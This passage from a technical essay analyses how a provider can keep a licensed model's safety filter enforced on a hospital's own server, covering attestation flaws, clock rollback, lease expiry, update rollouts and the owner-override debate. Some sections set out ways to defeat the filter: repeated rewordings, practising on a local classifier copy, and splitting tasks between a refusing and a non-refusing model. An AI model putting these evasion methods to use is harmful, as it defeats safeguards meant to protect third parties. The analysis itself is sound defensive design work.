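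A location check helps if someone other than the suspect guards the approved location. But the hospital's server belongs in the hospital, so the check succeeds even while the technician is opening the case. A check based on response time also fails if the attacker has the signing key, because a different machine near the measuring station can respond instead.

Even if the verified machine is in the right place, the client may be connected to a different one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on ways to tie attestation evidence to an encrypted connection. His team tested seven, and none prevented an attack in which the client verifies a genuine server but sends its data to a compromised one. The connection check in the hospital's attestation procedure therefore needs its own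 careful analysis.

A list of approved processors protects the provider better. If the provider accepts only processors it recorded at enrolment, a key from a second-hand server elsewhere will not work. Intel says platform owners can support this by showing which platform certificates they hold. But the hospital's processor is on the list, so the hospital can still extract that processor's key or use DDRop to make the processor sign a false measurement.

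Stronger memory encryption would address the cause. Some recent Xeons have an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, which Intel recommends as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that this mode would stop DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but would still let attackers forge the measurement of a virtual machine of their own. The mode therefore protects a cloud tenant from the operator better than it protects the provider from the hospital, because the hospital could start a rogue virtual machine itself.

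*Secure Scattered Memory* claims to provide replay protection with a performance overhead of only 10% compared with AES-XTS. If that figure holds up, the old trade-off may no longer be necessary. But a new scheme would have to be built into new processors, and existing servers could not get it through an update. Intel does not seem to be in a hurry to add one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the company will concentrate on TDX and plans protected connections to other devices, quantum-resistant encryption and better attestation. The article gives no dates for these features, and none of them would by itself restore freshness to memory.

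A tamper-responding enclosure detects an intrusion and erases the keys or stops the machine. O'Gara and colleagues consider such robust protection essential if AI hardware has to enforce rules against well-funded owners. AMD's Versal TR chips put some of this protection inside the chip's package. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that a second chip with sensors covers the back of the main one, where an attacker could otherwise watch the circuits with infrared light or disturb them with a laser. If someone tampers with the cover or removes it, the chip will not start. AMD says this tamper resistance does not make the chip tamper-proof.

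These chips are for defence systems, networks, finance and industry, not for large AI servers. A cover on the processor would not stop an interposer either, because the interposer sits outside it. The enclosure would also have to contain the memory modules, and probably the whole circuit board, despite the heat they produce. The hospital's technicians could then no longer replace a faulty memory module themselves. If a sensor raised a false alarm, the hospital would be unable to use the model until the provider had installed new keys.

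Inspection is cheaper but can miss an attack made between visits. The provider could seal the case and send someone every three months to check the seals and look for unfamiliar boards. However, WireTap extracted the key within 45 minutes, and an attacker can remove the board afterwards. The seal would then be the inspector's only evidence. Still, inspection makes the attack riskier for the hospital, which would have to explain a broken seal.

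### Guarded data centres and suspected operators

Intel and AMD can fairly say they never promised protection against these attacks. Intel described the limits in 2021 and tells customers to find out how well the machines they trust are physically protected. AMD refers to its technical paper on SEV-SNP.

This makes sense for rented cloud servers, the market the technology was built for. A large cloud company has guards and cameras, and its technicians usually gain nothing from changing one tenant's settings. De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways an attacker might still reach such a server, including a dishonest employee, tampering during delivery and an order from the authorities. The guards make at least the first of these harder.

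In the hospital, the guards work for the operator, who is the suspected attacker. Chuang and colleagues see the same mismatch in blockchain services, which use this hardware to avoid having to trust the operator. NVIDIA's design for licensed models is meant for customers' own premises, but it also leaves physical attacks out of scope.

Most hospitals would probably not try any of this to get a threshold of 0.60. The parts are cheap, but Chuang and colleagues also had to modify the operating system and work out how Intel's processors spread data over the memory modules. A hospital caught attempting such an attack could lose its licence and face a lawsuit. But less skill is needed now that the DDRop team is publishing its board designs, firmware and attack code. The provider's risk also grows with its number of customers. If it has 40, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of extracting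 the weights, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%.

A provider that cannot accept such a risk can require the hospital to keep the server in a third party's data centre, where the hospital's technicians have no access. The makers' assumptions would then roughly hold, and location checks would become useful, but the patients' data would leave the hospital's premises.

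## What an operator can do without breaking the protection

An operator can get around a protected setting without opening the server or stealing a key. The hospital's filter can be genuine, unaltered and correctly attested and still pass messages that the provider wanted to block, because the hospital supplies the requests, the date, the network connection and the disk. A machine can check only what reaches it through channels that the operator does not control. A signed message from the provider meets this condition even on the hospital's own cables, because the administrator can delay or discard it but cannot change it unnoticed. A reading from the hospital's clock or login system lacks this protection. In 2026 Tesla owners in several countries used this weakness to switch on a function that Tesla had locked.

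### Tesla's regional lock

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance package. The driver still has to supervise it, and many countries have not approved it. According to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers for unlocking restricted full self-driving*, Tesla builds the same computer into every car, so only software keeps FSD off where it isn't approved. In South Korea, a trade agreement exempts the US-built Model S, Model X and Cybertruck from local safety certification, and owners may use FSD in those cars but not in the Chinese-built ones, which make up more than 90% of Tesla's sales there.

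The devices that get around the lock cost about 500 euros, according to Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access*. They plug into the CAN bus, the internal network that connects the car's electronic parts. A basic CAN message carries no proof of who sent it, so a device on the network can imitate another part. IT之家's *80 名特斯拉韩国车主因非法破解激活 FSD 而被移送检方，查扣 21 台设备* cites Korean press reports that some owners paid about 30,000 won (roughly 20 dollars) for a device, and describes others who built their own from code on GitHub.

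Press accounts differ on what the device sends. Carscoops reports that it gives the car a false location in a region where Tesla may offer FSD. An engineer quoted in King of Computer Media's *Tesla FSD appears in China to crack the rental industry chain!* (2026) describes a false authorisation that makes the car change a stored value. DonanımHaber's *Tesla, Türkiye’de yasa dışı FSD kullanan araçlara gizlice müdahale etti* adds that the device works only if the owner has bought FSD or subscribes to it. In each account, the car still runs Tesla's own driving program, so a measurement of that program would match the expected value.

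Tesla Korea reported the weakness to the transport ministry, which warned owners on 31 March. DigitalToday reports that the ministry regards unlocking FSD as unauthorised modification of safety-relevant software, punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Korea and Government Warn Against Illegal FSD Activation* (2026), Tesla Korea stated in its own notice that the warranty covers a car only in its factory-certified state and that Tesla takes no responsibility for accidents involving unauthorised devices.

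In April Tesla began to disable FSD remotely. Electrek reports that the company looked for abnormal behaviour in the cars' logs, woke affected cars over the network and reset them to basic Autopilot, its simpler driver assistance. Some owners in China lost FSD permanently although they had paid for it. The notice on the car's screen began "Your vehicle has detected an unauthorized third-party device". Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* (2026) quotes a version in which Tesla added that some functions might return after a software update.

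The number of cars is unclear. Teslarati writes that over 100,000 owners in China "reportedly" installed such devices, while El Balad's *بعد اختراق 100 ألف سيارة.. تسلا تتخذ قرارا صارما* (2026) writes that Tesla detected more than 100,000 cars worldwide and disabled the function in them. Neither names a source for the number, so it is not a reliable count of installations or of disabled cars. A firmer but much smaller figure comes from a member of the Korean parliament, who gives 85 recorded activation attempts by 28 April in The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded*. Korea has about 180,000 Teslas.

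Remote disabling reduced the problem in Korea but did not end it. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request from Ministry of Land*, the ministry said on 23 April that attempts had fallen sharply that month, but some cars still showed new attempts, and the ministry asked the police to investigate. In October the Seoul police referred 80 owners to prosecutors and seized 21 devices. Some suspects had exchanged advice on how to keep the car from recording that FSD had been on, so the official count of 85 may be too low.

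Other owners keep their cars offline. In June, King of Computer Media described unlocked cars for rent in China at 100 yuan an hour. Photographs showed warnings behind the steering wheel not to update the software, use Tesla's charging stations or connect to Wi-Fi, because Tesla could detect and lock a car that went online. This account rests on a post on X, but the method is plausible, since Tesla cannot send a command to a car it cannot reach. Staying offline also prevents the car from receiving version 14.3 of the driving software, which, according to El Balad, is better at detecting tampering on the CAN bus.

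On 28 August a prominent Tesla fan account on X claimed that Tesla was giving some banned owners their access back. BASENOR's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026) repeats this rumour without confirmation from Tesla. Unlocking continued, and on 8 November the Chinese magazine D1EV livestreamed a test drive of an unofficially unlocked Model Y through Changsha. Krone's *Wegen Autotest* reports that Tesla threatened legal action and demanded the cars' chassis numbers within 48 hours. Tesla may therefore not have identified the cars from its own logs, although the demand could also have been a legal formality.

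### False locations and other false inputs

A carmaker can make such devices harder to build by giving each electronic part a secret key, which the part uses to add a check value to its messages. A device without a key could no longer imitate the location receiver. This protection works only if the keys stay inside the parts. A garage that replaces a part also needs the carmaker's help to enrol the new one.

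An authenticated sensor can still measure a false situation. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, signs its navigation data, which prevents forgery, but an attacker can still receive genuine signals in one place and rebroadcast them to a car in another. Electrek also describes devices that suppress the prompts a Tesla uses to check whether the driver is paying attention, and calls them arguably more dangerous than the regional unlock. The simplest are weights hung on the steering wheel, which make the sensor correctly measure a force that doesn't come from a hand.

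Comparing several sources makes deception harder because the owner has to falsify all of them consistently. A car could compare its satellite position with the mobile network's country code and the road signs in its camera images. But the owner can disconnect the mobile antenna, so the maker has to decide whether to treat a missing signal as evidence of tampering.

Sometimes the provider can avoid using the doubtful input. In Korea, permission to use FSD depends on where Tesla built the car, which never changes. Tesla could sign a permission for each eligible car, much as the hospital's provider signs a manifest for one server, and the driving computer could then enforce the rule without checking the car's location. It would still need the location if the car crossed a border.

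The hospital has a similar weak point if its settings depend on who is asking. For example, version 8 might keep the threshold at 0.30 for most staff but allow 0.60 for the poison-control team. If the filter gets the user's role from the hospital's login system, the administrator can add every employee to that team. The provider could give the real members smart cards that sign their requests. The rule would then rely on members not lending out their cards and on the hospital reporting when a member leaves.

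### Turning back the clock

In the earlier freeze attack, the server's last timestamp file dates from 31 May, still lists version 6 and expires on 7 June. If the filter takes the date from the server's clock, the administrator can set the clock back to 31 May on the evening of 6 June, and again every six days. The file then never expires by that clock, and the filter keeps blocking only at 0.60 and above.

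A confidential virtual machine can detect such a jump while it is running. Intel's TDX and recent AMD servers can give it a count of processor ticks that the hypervisor cannot alter. If the ticks show that six days have passed but the date is back at 31 May, the filter can reject the date. However, the ticks measure only elapsed time, so after a restart the filter has to get the date from somewhere else.

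The filter could save the latest date it has seen and refuse any earlier one. The saved date has to be in protected memory, such as the TPM's, because otherwise the administrator could restore an old copy of the disk, along with the old date. Even then, if the filter saves the date only once an hour, the administrator can restart it after 59 minutes with the clock set back to the last saved date, and those 59 minutes never count.

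To prevent this, the filter can move the saved date forward by one hour before each hour of operation. If 24 hours remain before the file expires, the hospital gets at most 24 more hours of service, however often it restarts the machine. This method takes 24 writes a day, so a TPM rated for 100,000 writes would last about 11 years. But hours when the machine is off still do not count, because the administrator can set the clock to the saved date before switching the machine back on. A hospital that ran the old filter for one hour a day could spread those 24 hours over 24 days.

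To limit the number of days and not only the hours of use, the filter needs a date from outside. It sends the provider a nonce and receives a signed reply containing the nonce and the time T. If d seconds pass between question and reply by the processor's own count, then when the reply arrives

T ≤ true time ≤ T + d

The filter should use T + d, because an estimate later than the true time can only make the settings expire early. An administrator therefore gains nothing by delaying the reply for a day. This method requires the provider's time server and a connection at every start, and the administrator can still block the reply.

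### Losing contact with the provider

If no reply arrives, the filter cannot detect whether the administrator unplugged the cable or a digger cut it in the street. The settings and the lease still expire even if no message arrives, so the provider has to decide in advance what the filter does once they expire.

| Behaviour after expiry | If the administrator cut the connection to keep 0.60 | If a digger cut the cable |
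|---|---|---|
| Continue with the last settings | The filter stays at 0.60 | Staff notice no difference |
| Refuse every request | The hospital loses the model | The hospital loses the model, including checks of drug interactions |
| Continue with a stricter threshold of 0.20 | The filter blocks more than version 7 would | Most requests still work, but the filter blocks more legitimate ones |

The stricter threshold looks like the best compromise for this hospital, because the hospital no longer gains anything by cutting the cable and an accidental disconnection does not stop the service. It works only if the fallback is at least as strict as any settings the provider may issue during the outage. If version 8 lowered the threshold to 0.10, a hospital that disliked the change could disconnect the server and stay at 0.20. The provider also has to put the fallback in the signed settings or the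 measured program, where the administrator cannot change it.

A fallback does not help if the provider wants to withdraw the model completely, for example because its weights have a dangerous flaw. In that case the filter has to stop eventually, but the hospital can have another way to reach the provider. The filter could display its nonce as a QR code, which an employee would photograph and send to the provider by mobile phone. The employee would then bring back a signed reply that extends the lease. The provider could demand a fresh attestation report by the same route, so a broken cable would be a weaker reason to let the old settings continue.

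Stopping a car can itself be dangerous. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway was using*, describes a crash on Interstate 4 in Florida that killed the driver of a Tesla Model 3 standing in a live traffic lane. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged, but state troopers could not explain why the car had stopped. Lambert does not link the stop to a lost connection or an expired permission, but a car that stopped in its lane when a permission expired would put people in the same danger.

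If permission expires during a trip, a carmaker could let the function keep running until the driver parks, then have the car refuse to start it again. An owner who has disconnected the car would gain at most the use of the function for the rest of that trip. Handing control back immediately would end the function sooner, but it relies on the driver being ready to take over.

The hospital can use the same approach over a longer period. The filter can warn staff two days before the lease ends, finish requests it has already accepted, and stop at a time when the pharmacy has enough people to check prescriptions by hand. The administrator controls the screens that show these warnings, so a careless or dishonest one could hide them from staff. The provider should also warn the hospital's management directly.

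### Restored disks and private trials

Restoring an old disk image can also reset the filter's count of blocked messages, unless the filter keeps the count in a monotonic counter. The count matters because the hospital can test the filter on its own server as often as it likes.

When a provider runs a chatbot itself, it can see one user submitting hundreds of variations of a forbidden question, and it can block the account. On the hospital's server nobody outside sees these trials. If each rewording has an independent chance p of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

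1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, an attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts, and over 99% in five thousand. At the speed Jin and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3 in an enclave, a thousand attempts would take about nine minutes and five thousand about 46 minutes. A real attacker would probably need fewer attempts, because they can keep the changes that seem to help. The filter should therefore return only "passed" or "blocked" and never the score, because the attacker could use the score to tell whether each change brought the message closer to the threshold.

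The provider can also limit the number of blocked messages each day. The limit has to apply to the whole machine, because a per-user limit does little when the administrator can create more accounts. But a busy hospital needs a high limit. If the filter blocks 1% of 86,400 ordinary requests a day, those requests alone use up 864 of the allowed blocks. A daily limit of 1,000 then leaves 136 for an attacker, who could complete a thousand trials in a little over a week. A lower limit would slow the attacker more, but on some days it would also lock out staff who had done nothing wrong.

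Limiting the number of attempts does not help if the attacker can practise on a copy of the classifier. If the provider used Llama Guard 3 unchanged, a hospital could test wordings on its own copy on another computer and send only a successful one to the protected filter. This would be harder if the provider trained its own classifier and kept it secret, though wordings that fool one classifier sometimes fool another.

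The provider can use logs to detect attempts that stay within the limit. The filter could number its log entries and sign them inside the confidential virtual machine, so that the provider would notice a changed or missing entry. The hospital has to forward the log, but the provider can refuse to renew each lease until it receives a complete one. The log needs the same protected memory as the limit, because otherwise the administrator could restore an old copy of the disk and generate a second log that looks harmless.

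Privacy restricts what the log may contain. The Investor reports that Korean privacy law limits the authorities' access to data from individual cars, which makes unauthorised FSD use hard to find. A hospital's messages contain patients' details, so its provider might receive only the times and number of blocked messages. These could show that 400 were blocked between 2 and 3 a.m., but not whether someone was attacking the filter or a faulty program kept resending the same prescription.

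### Passing the work to another model

The hospital can also leave the protected model unchanged and run a short program that tries each message on it first, then passes anything the filter blocks to an open model on another server. The provider's filter would work as intended on every request it received, and the attestation reports would be correct. Staff would see a single chat window and might not know which model had answered.

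Dividing a task between models is harder to detect. In 2024 Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that someone can combine a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that does not. The capable model solves the difficult parts, which look harmless individually, and the weaker one does the parts the capable model would refuse. For several harmful tasks, including writing code with deliberate security holes, the combination succeeded much more often than either model alone. A filter that judges one message at a time cannot block these harmless-looking requests without also blocking many ordinary ones.

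The provider could have the filter examine a series of messages together, or look for suspicious combinations in the logs. Both methods work only if the hospital sends enough of the task to the licensed model for a pattern to appear, and if the filter can connect requests from different accounts. The provider can also prohibit such use in the licence. But the second model runs on a machine that the provider's measurements do not cover, so proof of a breach would probably have to come from an employee or an inspection of the hospital's other servers.

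## Who may change the settings

So far the provider has decided everything about the hospital's threshold, and the protections have only had to stop the hospital from changing it. But a hospital has good reasons to adjust some settings itself, and a provider can make mistakes or abuse its position. The two parties therefore need rules about who may change which settings, and the filter has to enforce those rules against both.

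### Dividing the authority

The provider can set a limit and let the hospital choose within it. The provider's signed file then contains a maximum threshold, and the hospital signs a second file, with its own key, that contains its choice. The filter checks both signatures and calculates

effective threshold = min(provider's maximum, hospital's choice)

The filter uses the lower of the provider's and the hospital's thresholds because a lower threshold blocks more. Suppose the provider's maximum is 0.30 and the hospital, which has just hired many trainees, chooses 0.20. The filter uses 0.20 and blocks a message that scores 0.25, although the provider would have allowed it. If the hospital chooses 0.60 instead, the filter uses 0.30, and the pharmacist's question with a score of 0.45 stays blocked.

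Under this rule, either party can tighten the filter alone, but neither can loosen it beyond the other's limit unless both agree. The hospital's file needs less protection than the provider's, because even if the administrator deletes it or restores an old copy, the threshold cannot rise above 0.30. For lists, the model may use a tool only if both parties permit it, and the filter blocks a compound if either party forbids it.

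For some settings, neither direction is clearly safer. Keeping logs for longer helps the provider investigate misuse, but it also exposes patients' data for longer. Here the filter can require both parties to sign the same file, using a two-of-two threshold signature. This gives each party a veto, so it suits changes that can wait. If version 7 had needed the hospital's signature, the hospital could have kept the value at 0.60 by refusing to sign.

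The provider's power to lower the threshold also needs a limit, because a threshold of zero would block every message. The parties could agree on a minimum of, say, 0.10 and build it into the measured image, so that the filter rejects any lower value from the provider.

### Emergency override

Many hospitals let a doctor open a patient's record without the usual permission in an emergency, if the doctor gives a reason and somebody reviews it later. A filter could have a similar exception. Suppose several children arrive after swallowing a sedative, and the filter blocks the doctors' questions about lethal doses. Two senior doctors could insert smart cards and enter a reason, and the filter would raise its threshold to 0.60 for four hours.

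The filter should save the log entry in protected memory before it loosens anything, because otherwise the administrator could erase the evidence by cutting the power. The attestation report should also show that the override is active. The filter can time the four hours by counting processor ticks instead of relying on the hospital's clock. A restart should end the override.

The provider has to enrol the cards itself, because the hospital's administrator could enrol cards for two senior doctors who don't exist. Alternatively, the provider's own staff could approve each emergency request by sending a signed permit that contains a nonce from the filter. That gives the provider a chance to refuse, but someone has to be on duty all night, and a persuasive caller could deceive them.

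If nothing limited its use, a four-hour override could replace the ordinary settings, because six in a row cover a full day. If the filter allows three overrides a month and counts them with a monotonic counter, the hospital gets at most 12 hours out of 720, less than 2% of the time. But at one request per second, a single override covers 14,400 requests, and a person who wants a dangerous answer may need only one request. A later review can lead the provider to withdraw the cards, but the person would already have the answer. The provider should therefore also limit what the override unlocks, for example by keeping the list of forbidden compounds in force throughout.

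### The CrowdStrike update

A validly signed change from the right party can still do damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to the Windows computers it protects. The file caused more than 8 million of them to restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. No attacker was involved, so checking who had sent the file would not have prevented the failure.

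CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in the number of input fields. CrowdStrike's program on each computer, called the sensor, compares activity on the machine with patterns in the configuration files. A definition written in February listed 21 input fields for one type of pattern, but the sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm for months, because the files accepted any value in the 21st field and the sensor never read it. One of the patterns released on 19 July required a particular value in that field. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside the list and crashed Windows.

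CrowdStrike had a separate program to validate such files before release, but it was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The automated tests used 12 cases, all of which accepted any value in the last field. The sensor did not check that it was reading within the list. Four earlier files of the same type had worked, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives those successes as one reason the company trusted the new files.

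CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to configuration files, which went to every connected machine. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. It has since started releasing configuration files in stages and letting customers decide where and when to install them.

The hospital's provider could easily make a comparable mistake. If an employee types 30 instead of 0.30, the file will still have a valid signature, but the filter will block nothing because no score exceeds 1. A range check in the filter would catch this error but not a typo of 0.13, which is above the agreed minimum of 0.10 but would block many ordinary prescriptions. To catch that, the filter can run the new settings on a few hundred stored messages whose correct treatment is known, and reject the file if the results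 are far off. The test has to use the real filter, since CrowdStrike's validator was built on the mistaken assumption about the number of inputs. It also has to process messages, not only load the file, because CrowdStrike's sensor crashed when it first used the new pattern.

Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from any errors that remain. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected machines and waited, it would have crashed roughly 80,000 computers instead of 8 million. A provider with 40 customers could start with two. If customers may postpone an update, the provider must also set a deadline, or a hospital that prefers version 6 could postpone version 7 indefinitely.

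### Returning to a version that worked

CrowdStrike's new procedure includes rolling a file back when problems appear. The rollback protection on the hospital's server prevents this. Once the monotonic counter holds 8, the filter rejects version 7, even if version 8 is broken and the provider wants to restore version 7.

The provider usually solves this by signing the contents of version 7 again as version 9. The counter then works as before, and the hospital's administrator cannot force a return to the old contents because only the provider can sign. But the filter must still be able to receive version 9. Many of the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. The hospital's system is designed to prevent the administrator from doing that.

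The protected image should therefore include a small recovery program that starts even when the filter fails. It would only fetch, check and install settings, and would not pass requests to the model. A hospital that deliberately crashed its filter would then lose the service instead of getting looser settings.

The filter can also test version 8 before it raises the counter. If the test fails, version 7 is still acceptable and the service continues. An administrator who cuts the power during every test can keep version 8 out only until version 7 expires. A fault in version 8 that appears only after several days of use would still require version 9.

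### Protecting the operator from the provider

The hospital also needs protection from deliberate changes. Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, warns in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* that a program's maker can change the terms once people depend on it, so studying the program's restrictions before accepting them is not enough. Automatic updates may leave users no choice about accepting the new terms.

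One defence is a public log of signed settings. The filter accepts a file only with proof that the file's hash is in the log, so the provider cannot secretly send one hospital a special version. The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, so a proof needs about log₂ n hashes for n entries, or about 20 for a million. Independent parties have to compare the versions of the log that different people see, because whoever runs it could show one version to the hospital and another to everyone else. If the settings are secret, the log can hold only their hash, with a random value mixed in to prevent guessing. The hospital would then see that the settings had changed but not whether the change was reasonable.

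Advance notice gives the hospital time to test a change or object to it. The manifest can contain a starting date, and the filter can block a file until, say, seven days after it appeared in the log. Urgent corrections need an exception, which the filter could limit to changes that tighten a setting without taking it below the agreed minimum.

Notice and logs cover the settings file, but the program that reads it could contain a hidden command. If the build is reproducible, an auditor can confirm that the software image in the hospital was built from the published source code, then search that code for undisclosed ways to change or disable the filter. The auditor cannot check the classifier this way, because nobody can tell from its weights how it will score every message.

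The provider may also lose its keys or go out of business. With a lease of three days and one hour, the hospital would lose its model within about three days of the last renewal. To prevent this, the parties can give an escrow agent, such as a law firm, a long lease signed in advance and a copy of the model's key in protected hardware. The agent would release them if the provider became insolvent. The agent has to make that decision because the hospital's server cannot distinguish a provider that has closed from an unplugged cable. The hospital could then keep using the last settings, but nobody would correct them unless the agent also found a successor to sign new ones. To guard against lost keys, the parties can divide the root keys among the provider, the agent and an association of customers, so that any two of them can name replacements.

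### Owner override

Even with these safeguards, the hospital cannot overrule the provider on a machine the hospital owns. People have argued over whether owners should accept this ever since personal computers began to get security chips. By October 2002, Seth Schoen, a technologist at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), was working on a remedy called Owner Override, according to Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002).

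In *Trusted Computing*, Schoen (2003) accepted most of the new hardware's features, including protected memory and sealed storage. He objected to remote attestation because it proves facts about a computer to outsiders even when the owner would rather hide them. With attestation, a bank could refuse customers who used a browser it didn't approve of, and a company could stop its file servers from working with a competitor's software. At the time, people got around such restrictions by making one program imitate another, which attestation would prevent.

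Schoen's proposal would let an owner who is physically present make the computer sign a false report. *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, his shorter version for Linux Journal, specifies that the chip would sign register values the owner chooses. In the toy example of measured boot, the hospital's register holds 92 when the threshold is 0.60 and 62 when it is 0.30. With Owner Override, the hospital could set the threshold to 0.60 and have the chip sign 62, the value for 0.30. A virus could not do this because it is not physically present, so attestation would still reveal changes the owner did not know about. An employer could still control its computers because it owns them.

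Schoen admitted that this would rule out some uses. Game companies could not detect cheating, and nobody could send data to an adversary's computer and control what happened to it there, which is what the hospital's provider is trying to do. Schoen thought the benefits to owners outweighed the loss, but the companies developing the chips resisted the idea.

Freedom to Tinker's *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003) supported the proposal, arguing that it would keep most of the security benefits. *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), an unsigned reply on the blog Unlimited Freedom, argued that attestation with an override was as useless as a certificate system in which anyone may forge certificates. It also disputed Schoen's starting point, which compared attestation with a world where owners get the same services without it. According to the reply, some services would exist only because of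 attestation, so an owner who disliked the conditions could decline the service and lose nothing. Schoen thought that choice was not really free, because a powerful company can make it very hard to refuse.

Stallman went further than Schoen and rejected the goal of controlling what people do with data on their own machines. He described programs that lose functions unless they keep downloading new rules, which is close to a lease. In 2015 he judged the security chips in PCs harmless because nobody had made attestation work for copy protection. By 2022 he had changed his mind, because newer chips supported attestation and Google's equivalent for Android already prevented some banking apps from running on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android.

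That example supports Schoen's point about pressure, since people can hardly do without a bank. The hospital has more freedom because it can run other software on the same server or choose another model, although it would have little choice if every supplier of medical models imposed the same terms. The filter's threshold is also partly there to protect other people, such as a child whom someone wants to poison, whereas a phone's operating system mainly affects its owner. Protecting others is the best argument for a setting that the owner cannot remove, but it applies less well to a list that keeps a summary feature from embarrassing its maker.

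### Remote controls in AI chips

The argument returned in 2025 with governments on both sides. China's internet regulator claimed that NVIDIA could locate its H20 chips and shut them down remotely. The heise online article *USA grants first licenses for export of Nvidia GPUs to China* found no evidence for this. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, published a denial after the regulator summoned the company.

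NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure that attackers could also use. It cites the serious flaws researchers found in the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. The company accepts user-controlled software that can locate or erase a device. It compares building in a kill switch to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the parking brake. Some carmakers already have a milder form of this power. Tesla, for example, has remotely withdrawn its driver-assistance package.

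Supporters of built-in controls worry about chips that end up with a different owner. The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee argues in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs to be confident that its exports do not reach the Chinese military. *Action Alert* (2026), from the national security lobbying group FDD Action, urges Congress to support the bill for similar reasons.

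The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

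The Chip Security Act is milder than the debate about kill switches suggests. The committee's text, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, allows periodic inspections instead of electronic tracking. Rehman objects that an owner who can predict an inspection can move the evidence first. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the system would locate diverted chips but could not disable them. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence before connecting.

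Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. The same week, NVIDIA announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are. NVIDIA had introduced this software a year earlier as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips. It had contrasted optional software of this kind with a kill switch, but the software is no longer optional for those cloud companies.

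Licences address part of NVIDIA's objection. A chip that stops when its licence runs out needs no secret channel for a shutdown command, and someone who stole the signing key could issue licences but could not revoke those already installed. But if the licensing office failed, or a government ordered it to stop issuing licences, every chip would eventually halt. The hospital faces the same danger with its provider's leases, though it agreed to those in a contract.

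### What the law requires

EU law protects safety settings in several acts, which differ in how they treat the owner. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, would normally cover a robot that picks medicines in the hospital's pharmacy, but it would not cover the hospital's server. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III requires the manufacturer to identify software and data that are critical for safety and to protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software it has installed and must collect evidence of any intervention in the software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not.

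The section makes no exception for owners, so the manufacturer has to consider a hospital that wants the robot to move faster than its safety limit. But the word "adequately" does not specify how strong the protection must be, and collecting evidence of a change, as the section requires and as measured boot does, does not prevent the change. A related section requires a log of safety software installed after the sale, and the log must remain available for five years after each installation.

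The cybersecurity rule in Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. A hospital that runs its own licensed system is not obviously a third party, so the article does not clearly require protection against the operator. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The pharmacist's model might belong to the second group if it counts as a medical device.

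Under the Act, an operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the provider's legal duties for it. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original safety assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. If the provider has assessed thresholds from 0.10 to 0.30, the hospital can choose 0.20 without becoming the provider. If the hospital forces the threshold to 0.60, it might well become the provider. The law then makes the hospital responsible for the change but does not physically prevent it.

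The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start on 11 December 2027, gives users more authority. It covers most software and connected devices, but not medical devices or cars. Manufacturers must protect programs and configuration against changes "not authorised by the user" and let users opt out of any automatic security updates. A stricter content filter is probably not a security update, but a provider that delivers both in one file could have trouble separating them.

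United Nations Regulation No. 156, which the EU has adopted, requires carmakers to protect the authenticity and integrity of software updates. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. A carmaker that blocks rollback must therefore keep the old version usable until the new one has installed correctly, or make sure the car is safe without either.
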